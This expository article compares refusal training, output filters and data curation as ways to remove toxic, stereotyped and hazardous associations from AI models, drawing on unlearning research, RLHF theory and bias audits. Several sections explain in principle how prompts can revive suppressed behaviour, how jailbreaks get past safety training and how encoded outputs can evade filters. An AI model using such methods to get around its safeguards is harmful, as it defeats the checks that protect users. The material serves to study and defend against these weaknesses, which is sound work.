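# Refusals and Output Filters Compared with Changes to Training Data for Removing Harmful Associations from AI Models

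## How harmful associations enter a model and where developers can act

A harmful association in an AI model is a learned link that makes the model more likely to produce toxic language, a stereotype or dangerous information in some context. Models learn these links from their training data, which for language models is mostly text that developers copy from the public web, and for image generators is pictures with captions. Developers have three main ways to respond. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks what it classes as harmful. Data curation changes the training data, often by filtering, which deletes harmful items before the model learns from them. Researchers disagree about how far each method removes an association rather than merely hiding it.

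### From word counts to associations

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token in web-scale text from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The training algorithm lowers the average penalty by adjusting the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between its processing units. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

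Suppose a crawl of the web contains the phrase "the Varns are", about an invented people, 1,000 times, and "lazy" follows it 300 times. For other peoples, "lazy" follows only 2% of such phrases. A model that fits this text well will give "lazy" a probability near 0.30 after "the Varns are", fifteen times the figure for other groups. The count is the same whether the 300 sentences were insults, jokes or quotations in an article against prejudice.

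Real text has skews of this sort. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) counts how often 58 words for groups and 178 words for traits occur together in BOLD, a benchmark of very short prompts. Knowing the group reduced uncertainty about the accompanying occupation or descriptor by almost one bit, roughly as much as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question would. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a collection of social media posts in which over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic. Researchers assembled those posts to study bias, and ordinary web text is milder. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports toxicity classifier results for WebText, the corpus of about 8 million documents on which OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2, and for an open replica of it. The classifier rated 4.3% of WebText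 and 2.1% of the replica as toxic. The toxic share of WebText comes to some 340,000 documents, although OpenAI had used a blocklist to keep offensive forums out.

Training compresses such counts into the same weights the model uses for everything else, so there is no table of them for a developer to edit. Because the weights are shared, the link between Varns and laziness can also appear in text that was not in the crawl, such as a story in which the Varn character loses his job.

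### Three kinds of association

Toxic language is the most visible kind of harmful association. The usual working definition comes from Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, and covers comments so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they are likely to drive people out of a discussion.

Stereotypes often contain no offensive words. *ToxiGen* is a dataset of 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements are toxic, but 98.2% of the full set contain no slur or swearword. One toxic example is the claim that a group was bred for sport and entertainment. Some stereotypes even sound complimentary. A list of banned words does not catch stereotypes phrased in these ways.

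Hazardous knowledge consists of precise facts or methods that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a pathogen or by breaking into a computer network. It concerns what a model can answer correctly, whereas toxicity and stereotyping are propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that a training objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed around toxicity lowered it by 6–24%. Results from filtering training data also differ between hazardous knowledge and propensities.

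### From web crawl to product

Developers begin by collecting web pages and cleaning them. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order at that time as filtering for quality, then deleting duplicates, then filtering for toxicity. Curation at this stage changes how often associations appear in the text, before pretraining encodes those frequencies in the model's weights.

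Pretraining on the cleaned text produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant. Pretraining often ends with a shorter run on selected, higher-quality text, and a filter applied only to the main crawl misses any harmful material in that text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material, and filtered both.

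Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, refusal training, and methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Developers choose the examples for all of these, so they can curate data at this stage too. Refusal training changes the weights, but it targets responses to requests that look harmful, and a model can learn to refuse those requests without losing anything it learned in pretraining.

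At deployment, the developer puts the model behind an interface and can add an output filter. The filter does not change the weights, so anyone who obtains them can run the model without it. This is normal for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download.

| Method | Where it acts | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Before and during pretraining; choice of post-training examples | The text from which the model learns its probabilities | Material that a user or search tool supplies later |
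| Refusal training | Post-training | Weights, so that the model declines requests it recognises as harmful | The pretraining data, and possibly most of what the model learned from it |
| Output filter | Deployment | What reaches the user | The model itself |

Developers increasingly combine these measures, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Combining them can make a product safer while leaving it unclear which measure, if any, removed an association.

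### Suppression and removal

Suppression leaves an association encoded in a model but makes it seldom show in the output. Removal means the model no longer encodes the association, so restoring it is about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. The distinction matters most in research on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget chosen material without retraining it from scratch. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by which of the two outcomes they aim for. They class both training a model to reject questions and methods that act on the output as suppression. Their ideal is a model retrained on everything except the material to forget. If *p\** is that model's output probabilities and *p*ᵤ is the treated model's, the task is to minimize the distance *D*(*p*ᵤ, *p\**).

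Outputs may not show whether an association has been removed, because two models can behave identically while using very different computations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) instead defines removal by the weights. Its example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *θ* the weights after training and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero. This means that if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from chance variation in training.

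Researchers can only approximate that quantity for a large model, so they also use less direct evidence. The easiest to gather is the model's behaviour on indirect questions. A model that denies that Varns are lazy may still write lazy Varns into its fiction. *StereoTales* (2026) fixes one attribute of a story's main character, lets the model write freely, and counts which other attributes the model adds. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses 211 short biographies and 200 names. It keeps each biography constant, changes only the person's name, and has the model make a forced choice about, for example, the person's employability. An association that appears in such a test is still in the model, but a different test might reveal one that does not appear.

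Traces inside the model are a second source of evidence. When a model refuses, researchers can still read the probabilities it assigned to the answers it did not give. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, did this with 26 models and survey data on cultural values from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. During refusals, the hidden probabilities often tracked the survey responses better than the models' freely written answers did. This result shows that a model can retain knowledge it refuses to express, although cultural values are not a harmful association. Researchers also train probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept in the model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. A failed probe does not prove that the knowledge is gone, either.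 Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activity on hazardous text, although suitably worded prompts still extract the knowledge.

The amount of retraining needed to restore an association is a more reliable sign of whether it was removed. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. A typical run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. For every method they tried on knowledge from pretraining, accuracy on the test questions returned to at least 88% of its original level. Since the retraining could not have taught the models those answers, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

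The time or number of examples needed to restore an association is informative only when compared with what a model that never saw the data would need to learn it. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, every unlearned model of celebrity faces regained the forgotten attribute more readily than a model retrained without it, a sign of suppression. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models regained less than the retrained one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, produced a much larger gap in that direction by filtering medical text out of pretraining and also training the model against such text as it learned. At one billion parameters, bringing this model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did after filtering alone. A gap this large is better read as an added obstacle to learning than as more complete removal.

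Even this comparison can mislead if the test questions are too similar to those used in training. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained models on made-up facts and then applied unlearning. Some treated models matched a retrained reference on the training questions, but on held-out questions they still assigned the supposedly forgotten facts much higher probability than a model that had never learned them.

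### How researchers keep score

*RealToxicityPrompts* is the standard test for toxic language. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective API scores every continuation from 0 to 1. Researchers then calculate the score of the worst continuation, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts that yield at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, that share was 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on harmless ones.

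*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses *ToxiGen* in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first tests whether a model can tell toxic statements from benign ones, and a higher score is better. The second prompts the model and measures how toxic its continuations are, on a scale of 0 to 100 where lower is better. Both scores can rise together, because a model can get better at detecting toxic language while also producing more of it. In *OPT* (2022), Meta's researchers suspected this had happened to their model. They attributed its high toxicity to unmoderated social media text, which they thought had made it more likely both to generate toxic language and to detect it.

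Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out, and it depends on who or what judges success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two models. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The evaluators were more consistent when the difference was large, and all eight agreed on which of two attacks was stronger, by 58 to 91 percentage points. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must concern coherent, comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A difference of a few percentage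 points between separate studies therefore usually deserves little weight.

Tests of hazardous knowledge are mostly multiple-choice. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) uses expert-written questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for dangerous information, without disclosing it. With four options, blind guessing scores 25%, so Atil and colleagues rescale an accuracy *R* as (*R* − 0.25) / 0.75, which turns a raw 40% into 0.20. But a model can score higher than 25% without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model with that score might know no biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

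### The question of forgetting

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues compared ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was a word ban, similar to today's output filters but cruder, which set the probability of listed slurs and swearwords to zero. It lowered the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text from 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic web documents lowered the share to 23%, but the retrained model still produced toxic text for 59% of toxic prompts.

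The result led them to ask whether language models can "ever fully 'forget' toxic pretraining data" through further training. They guessed that toxicity persisted because the model had memorised toxic passages, or because such passages might be more salient to it and so harder to unlearn. Their experiment could not show whether further training had suppressed the toxic associations or partly removed them, because they had no copy of GPT-2 trained without the toxic documents. Later researchers, including O'Brien and colleagues, built such controls by training matched models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered data, using the same architecture with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens for each.

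## What theory predicts about safety training and filtering

In one common kind of post-training, developers score a model's answers and train it to earn higher scores. Theory gives a formula for the best possible result of this training, in which harmful answers become rarer but not impossible. This partly answers whether such training makes a model forget harmful associations.

### The optimum of reward training

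Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a reward model, a program trained on human judgements that gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers then adjust the language model to raise its average score. With no other constraint, the ideal model would give the single highest-scoring answer every time, an outcome that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. To avoid it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

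average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model and π the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible model is then

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where the normalising constant *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any model π, the objective equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

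If rewards are finite, exp(*r*/β) is greater than zero, so any answer the reference model could produce keeps some probability. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call such training support-preserving. The support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero.

Suppose the reference model answers a certain prompt harmfully 20% of the time, so the odds of a harmful answer are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The reward model scores the safe answers 5 points higher, and β is 1. Ideal training multiplies the odds by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, lowering the share of harmful answers to about 0.17%, or one in 600. With β at 5, the same reward gap would lower it only to 8.4%.

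Now suppose someone rewords the prompt so that the reward model gives the harmful and safe answers the same score. The odds are multiplied by exp(0), which is 1, so the harmful share stays at 20%. If the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful answers 5 points higher, the share rises to 97%.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula describes the probabilities of outputs, not how a model computes them. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers could choose a stricter target, which sets the probability of any text containing a curse word to zero and leaves all other text in its original proportions. An output filter that discards each answer containing a curse word and draws another produces exactly this distribution without changing the model, so the probability of cursing can be zero even when cursing has only been suppressed.

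A probability above zero also doesn't show that an association has survived. Language models normally compute their probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Even a model that had never read about the Varns would give "lazy" some tiny probability after "the Varns are", so testing for removal still requires a comparison with such a model.

Real training also falls short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured the shortfall on two tasks: giving safe answers to prompts designed to elicit harm, and summarising Reddit posts. DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, earned substantially less reward than the formula allows for the same distance from the reference model. Best-of-N sampling, which draws *N* answers and returns the highest-scoring one, came close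 to the limit, though at the largest distances it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so it removes nothing from the model.

Errors in the reward model can do more damage than weak optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the resulting loss grows exponentially with the size of the error divided by β. If the reward model overrates a harmful answer by one point, that answer's odds are 2.7 times too high when β is 1 and 7.4 times too high when β is 0.5. Lowering β to push harmful answers further down therefore also amplifies the effect of the reward model's errors. Developers have other ways to limit drift from the reference model, and according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

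The example also treated each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one wording may or may not reduce harm on another that the reward model never scored. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open how well its models generalise beyond their training prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that RLHF can generalise from limited feedback if the training data cover the relevant features of answers and the rewards are a weighted sum of those features. The paper warns that relying on its guarantees in safety-critical uses could lead developers to underestimate errors.

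When refusal training uses only example answers, the ideal model instead matches those examples. If none of them is harmful, the ideal probability of a harmful answer to those prompts is zero. Behaviour on other prompts again depends on how the training generalises.

### The arithmetic of filters

If the same model, with 20% of its answers harmful, has an output filter that misses 5% of them, then 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all answers are harmful and reach the user. Measured miss rates vary widely with the topic and the classifier. If the filter blocks no harmless answers, 81 of every 100 answers reach the user, and 1.2% of those are harmful. A user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer if the answers are independent.

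If the filter and the reward model make unrelated mistakes, combining the filter with ideal reward training would lower the rate to 0.17% × 5%, less than one answer in 10,000. But if both miss a euphemism, the harmful share of answers to that prompt stays at 20%, and the filter may let nearly all of those harmful answers through.

The same calculation applies to filtering training data. If 1.2% of the data are unsafe and the filter catches 95% of them, the unsafe data left over make up about 0.06% of the original data. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, that is 300 million tokens.

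Neither calculation gives the final rate of harm, because a model can generalise from what remains. For an output filter, the 20% and the 5% are averages over some set of prompts, and the model can respond to new prompts with harmful text in forms that the filter's designers never tested. The estimate for a data filter is even further from the final rate, because the model's response depends on frequencies in the training data associated with the particular prompt rather than across the whole dataset.

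In the imaginary web crawl, "lazy" followed "the Varns are" in 300 of 1,000 cases, against 2% for other peoples. If a filter deletes 95% of those 300 sentences, 15 remain out of 715, or 2.1%, which is close to the rate for other peoples. If it instead deletes the 200 open insults but misses 100 jokes and quotations, "lazy" follows in 100 of 800 cases, or 12.5%, still about six times the rate for other peoples. That filter might nevertheless catch 95% of the unsafe text in the whole corpus. A model could also rebuild the link from stories about unemployed Varns that no toxicity filter would flag. Image generators can likewise produce some unsafe pictures even when their training set contained none.

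Generalisation also has limits, and a model may learn very little from rare material. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) proved in *Mission Impossible* that, with high probability, a pretrained model's expected error in imitating the harmful part of its training data is at most (*E* + ϱ)/*s*, where *E* is the model's average error on the training data, ϱ is an allowance for the limited size of the sample, and *s* is the share of training prompts that concern harmful topics. Errors run from 0, for perfect imitation, to 1.

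Suppose *E* + ϱ is 0.003. If *s* is 1.2%, the error can be at most 0.25, so the model must imitate the harmful material fairly well. If filtering lowers *s* to 0.06%, the upper limit rises to 5, which adds no constraint because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway. This kind of theory therefore explains why unfiltered models pick up harmful associations, but it does not predict what a filtered model will learn.

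### Whether a prompt can bring rare behaviour back

A harmful answer with a probability of 0.17% sounds like a small problem, but that figure belongs to one prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether some other prompt can always make rare bad behaviour common. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

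P = *w* P₋ + (1 − *w*) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and *w* is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A prompt shifts the weights as evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses, so text more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the weight of P₋. If each sentence of such text multiplies the odds of P₋ over P₊ by about exp(*d*), then roughly log(1/*w*)/*d* sentences are enough to give the two components equal weight.

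The theorem turns this reasoning into a guarantee. It scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ. For any small ε, there is then a prompt of

(log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / *d*

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

Because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as *w* shrinks, every incomplete remedy has a limited effect. With *d* at 5, making the bad component a million times rarer lengthens the required prompt by fewer than three sentences. If *w* fell in proportion to the harmful share in the earlier example, from 20% to 0.17%, the prompt would need about one more sentence. A data filter that catches 95% of harmful text would add only 0.6 of a sentence, if *w* followed the share of such text in the data. Wolf and colleagues also considered best-of-N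 sampling, which adds log(*N*)/*d* sentences, or less than one for 64 candidates. The theorem stops applying only when *w* is zero.

How far the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions. Treating the model's distribution as a mixture excludes no models, because any distribution can be written as one. Two other assumptions are more demanding: P₋ must stay badly behaved after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from P₊ by at least *d* per sentence however long the text becomes. The theorem does not show that real models contain such a component, and a model that had learned to recover whenever a text turned harmful might not.

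Wolf and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model Meta released in 2023. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a finished model, they trained a separate copy to display an undesired trait and used it as a stand-in. On a test of agreeableness, about three sentences of the stand-in's text were enough to shift the chat model to the undesired behaviour, close to the length their fitted estimates implied. Their estimate of *d* was about five times as large for the chat model as for its base model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

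The traits in these tests were propensities, which the theorem suits best. A prompt can push a model towards acting like a willing expert, but it cannot supply hazardous knowledge the model never learned unless the prompt itself contains it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, repeats that methods which only weaken bad behaviour cannot guarantee safety against adversarial prompts. This does not show how often such prompts succeed or how hard they are to find.

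Su and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. They proved that, under their assumptions, safety training cannot rule jailbreaks out. One of those assumptions is that safety training does not eliminate the harmful answers learned in pretraining, so the theorem cannot be evidence that safety training only suppresses them.

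### Limits on what a filter can recognise

An output filter has to judge what a text means or does. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can do this reliably in every case. Their first argument concerns computer code and relies on Rice's theorem (1953). By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour falls into a given class, such as malware, unless the class contains all behaviours or none. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also rules out only perfect sorting. A filter can still block every program it cannot verify as harmless, though it would also block many harmless ones.

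Their second argument holds for texts of limited length. If a user can have the model disguise its answer with a reversible code unknown to the filter, any innocent-looking string might be a forbidden text in disguise. A filter that must block disguised text whenever the recipient may be able to decode it can therefore be consistent only by allowing everything or allowing nothing.

This proof assumes that the model encodes its output without error. Models in 2023 often made mistakes at such tasks, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running programs to solve this. The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the output, so it does not cover the many real filters that also read the user's request. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user may be able to assemble something harmful from several individually harmless answers. Even a filter that judges each answer correctly would not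 prevent this, but the user must already know how to combine the answers.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its results on cryptography. Its main theorem concerns filters that check prompts before the model sees them. If time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no such filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones while running significantly faster than the model. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a fixed amount of computation that extra processors cannot speed up. A model with enough computing time could solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt and find a harmful instruction inside, but a much faster filter could not tell that prompt from a harmless one.

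A companion theorem covers output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. Both the second model and the measure of harm were constructed for the proof.

Both theorems are existence proofs, so they do not show that any deployed model is like the ones constructed in the proofs. Ball and colleagues concede that the constructed models may behave in contrived ways, but they defend the results as a warning because weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, is stronger than an existence proof can establish for a particular product. The theorems also do not cover filters that can inspect a model's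 internal activity.

How well an output filter catches harmful associations depends largely on whether the harm is visible in the answer. Ball and colleagues note that filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem does not rule out catching a plain slur. Their example of harm that is difficult to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from clients with certain characteristics. Stereotypes can escape a filter for a simpler reason that does not involve cryptography. When a model rates otherwise identical people differently because of their names, each rating may look reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares many ratings, which a filter that checks one answer at a time does not do.

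Dutt and colleagues tried to measure the limits of filtering directly. One of their filters drew up to 64 answers to each adversarial prompt and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. For Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% with one answer to 28% with 16, but only to 26% with 64. For a model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 9%. They interpret the plateau as a "harm floor" that remains because training and filtering leave harmful outputs possible.

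Their theory does not explain a floor that high. A filter that replaced every answer with a refusal would have a harm rate of zero, so there can be a floor only if the filter must pass on one of the model's own answers. Even then, if each of the 16 answers had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all of them would be harmful only about once in a million prompts, and a filter that recognised harm perfectly would fail no more often than that. The measured plateau must come mostly from harmful answers that the filter scored as safe, or from prompts on which nearly every answer counted as harmful. The labels add uncertainty, because Dutt and colleagues also used keyword rules, not human judges, to decide which answers were harmful.

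## Audits and incidents in deployed models

Usually only the developer of a deployed model has its training data and earlier versions, so auditors work from the model's answers. They commonly ask about the same groups both openly and indirectly, and treat a difference between the answers as a sign that safety training has hidden a stereotype without removing it. Audits have found many such differences, but these are weaker evidence of suppression than they appear, partly because of how auditors word the questions and partly because few auditors know how the model answered before its developer tried to improve it.

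### Direct and indirect questions

A direct question names the groups and asks for a judgement, such as whether a Varn or someone else should get a job. An indirect question asks for something else, such as a story or a missing word, and the stereotype appears only if the model introduces it. Refusal training should affect answers to direct questions more, because those questions look more harmful. If training removed the link between Varns and laziness, the stereotype should become rarer in answers to both kinds of question, but if training only suppressed the link, the stereotype should become rarer in answers to direct questions and stay common in answers to indirect ones.

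Psychologists use a similar contrast to study people, who may not admit to a prejudice or may not know they have one. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a participant sorts words or names with two keys, and the experimenter changes which categories share a key. The test is based on the assumption that people respond faster and make fewer errors when they associate the categories that share a key. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applies the test to words in Standard Dutch and in Straattaal, and to people with and without a migration background.

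Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) into a labelling exercise for language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) and *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). The model receives a list of words and must put one of two group labels next to each. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the exercise and gives the scoring rule. Researchers calculate the share of words in each of two categories that the model paired with the stereotypical group, add the two shares and subtract 1. If a model pairs 8 of 10 words about idleness with Varns and 7 of 10 words about hard work with another people, it scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A model that labels every word "Varn" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a preference for one label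 does not count as a stereotype. Bai and colleagues tested eight models that showed little bias on direct questions and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether models show racial bias when race isn't mentioned. They gave models matched texts in African American English and Standardised American English and asked what the writer was like. The newer models used mostly favourable adjectives when asked about African Americans by name, but much more negative ones when shown only the dialect. The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a sample of the defendant's language, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English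 and 62.1% of speakers of Standardised American English. Those models are now old, but researchers have since repeated the dialect test on models before and after safety training and looked for the hidden bias in models' internal activity.

Indirect tests can also detect knowledge that nobody would want to remove. For example, a model must associate Brahmins, traditionally India's priestly caste, with ritual purity to explain the caste system. When a test requires a label for every word, a model that only knows a stereotype may give the same answers as one that would act on it. The imaginary trial is closer to real harm because the task did not call for a stereotype.

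### Seven models on seven tasks

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and indirect questions on a larger scale, with about 45,000 prompts and seven models. It covered nine types of bias: gender, caste, race, religion, social class, health, accent, party politics and geography. Two of the seven tasks are direct. In Decision Making, the model chooses between people from two groups, and in QA Plausibility, it chooses which of two sentences about different groups makes more sense. Four tasks are indirect: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, choosing how a story continues, and a version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The seventh, a short essay, is between direct and indirect.

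The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model explicitly declines. The Stereotype Score is the share of stereotypical choices among its responses, excluding refusals and off-topic replies. Kumar and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as no preference.

Kumar and colleagues open with an example about caste. When a user asks whether a Brahmin or a Chamar, a member of a caste long treated as untouchable, should lead a temple committee, the model declines on the grounds that caste should not determine leadership. But when the user asks it to complete "The ____ person was considered pure and sacred" with one of four groups, it picks Brahmin. It also writes a negative continuation of a sentence about a Chamar entering the temple when asked. The researchers conclude that safety training has redirected the bias without removing it.

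Their scores mostly do not fit that conclusion. If safety training kept stereotypes out of direct answers, the models should score lower on the direct tasks than on the indirect ones, but four of the seven score higher.

| Model | Decision Making (direct) | QA Plausibility (direct) | Sentence Completion (indirect) | Average, 2 direct tasks | Average, 4 indirect tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
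| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Across all seven models, stereotype scores average 0.76 on the direct tasks and 0.69 on the indirect ones. Kumar and colleagues put most weight on GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 1.00 on Decision Making, a direct task, and 0.574 on Sentence Completion, an indirect one. This model chose the stereotype whenever it made a direct choice, and produced stereotypes less often when the question was disguised. This large gap is the opposite of what we would expect if the model hid stereotypes when asked directly.

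Kumar and colleagues point to refusals as the mechanism. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of prompts in the direct task, Decision Making, but only 1.6% in the indirect task, Sentence Completion. If refusals count as free of stereotypes and the model answered everything else, the stereotyped share is about 77% for the direct task and 56% for the indirect one, so the direct task still shows more stereotyping, contrary to the refusal explanation. But the paper lists 2,478 Decision Making prompts and only 1,227 scored answers from this model. If the model received each prompt once, more than a quarter of its replies were neither refusals nor usable choices. Counting those as free of stereotypes too would lower the direct share to about 50%, slightly below the indirect one. The comparison between the two tasks therefore depends on how one counts replies without a usable choice.

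Decision Making also makes it hard to give a fair answer. In one template, two people arrive at a feast, only one may eat with the village elders, and the model must name that person in one word. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal model would refuse, but the score ignores refusals, so a model that refused 99 of 100 prompts and gave one stereotypical answer would also score 1.00.

Other tasks also have flaws. The story task offers three continuations, one of them stereotyped, so random choices would score 0.33 rather than 0.5. Six of the seven models scored below 0.33. In QA Plausibility, the marginalised group is always in the first sentence, so a model that tends to prefer whichever sentence comes first would look prejudiced, and one that prefers the second would look unusually fair. The IAT prompt includes an instruction to assign roles according to "common societal perceptions",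 which amounts to a request for the stereotype.

GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers on three tasks, including its own answers, and it has the lowest score of the seven models on all three. Two of the researchers checked 150 of its judgements and mostly agreed with them. They checked only its overall accuracy, so it may still have judged its own answers leniently, and the 0.574 figure depends on those answers.

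The scores show that a model can look fair or prejudiced depending on the test format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 and 0.91 on the two direct tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.99 on the indirect ones. A developer or critic who reports only one benchmark could easily choose one that supports their case.

A comparison within a single task gives better evidence of suppression. Kumar and colleagues kept the fill-in-the-blank format the same and varied whether the descriptions were positive or negative. For race, the models refused 3.4% of the positive prompts and 13.6% of the negative ones. For caste, the rates were 1.0% and 8.7%, so the models were more likely to call a Brahmin pure than to call a Chamar polluted. For social class and accent, the difference was less than one percentage point. When the models answered, they almost always chose the stereotypical group, whether the description was positive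 or negative.

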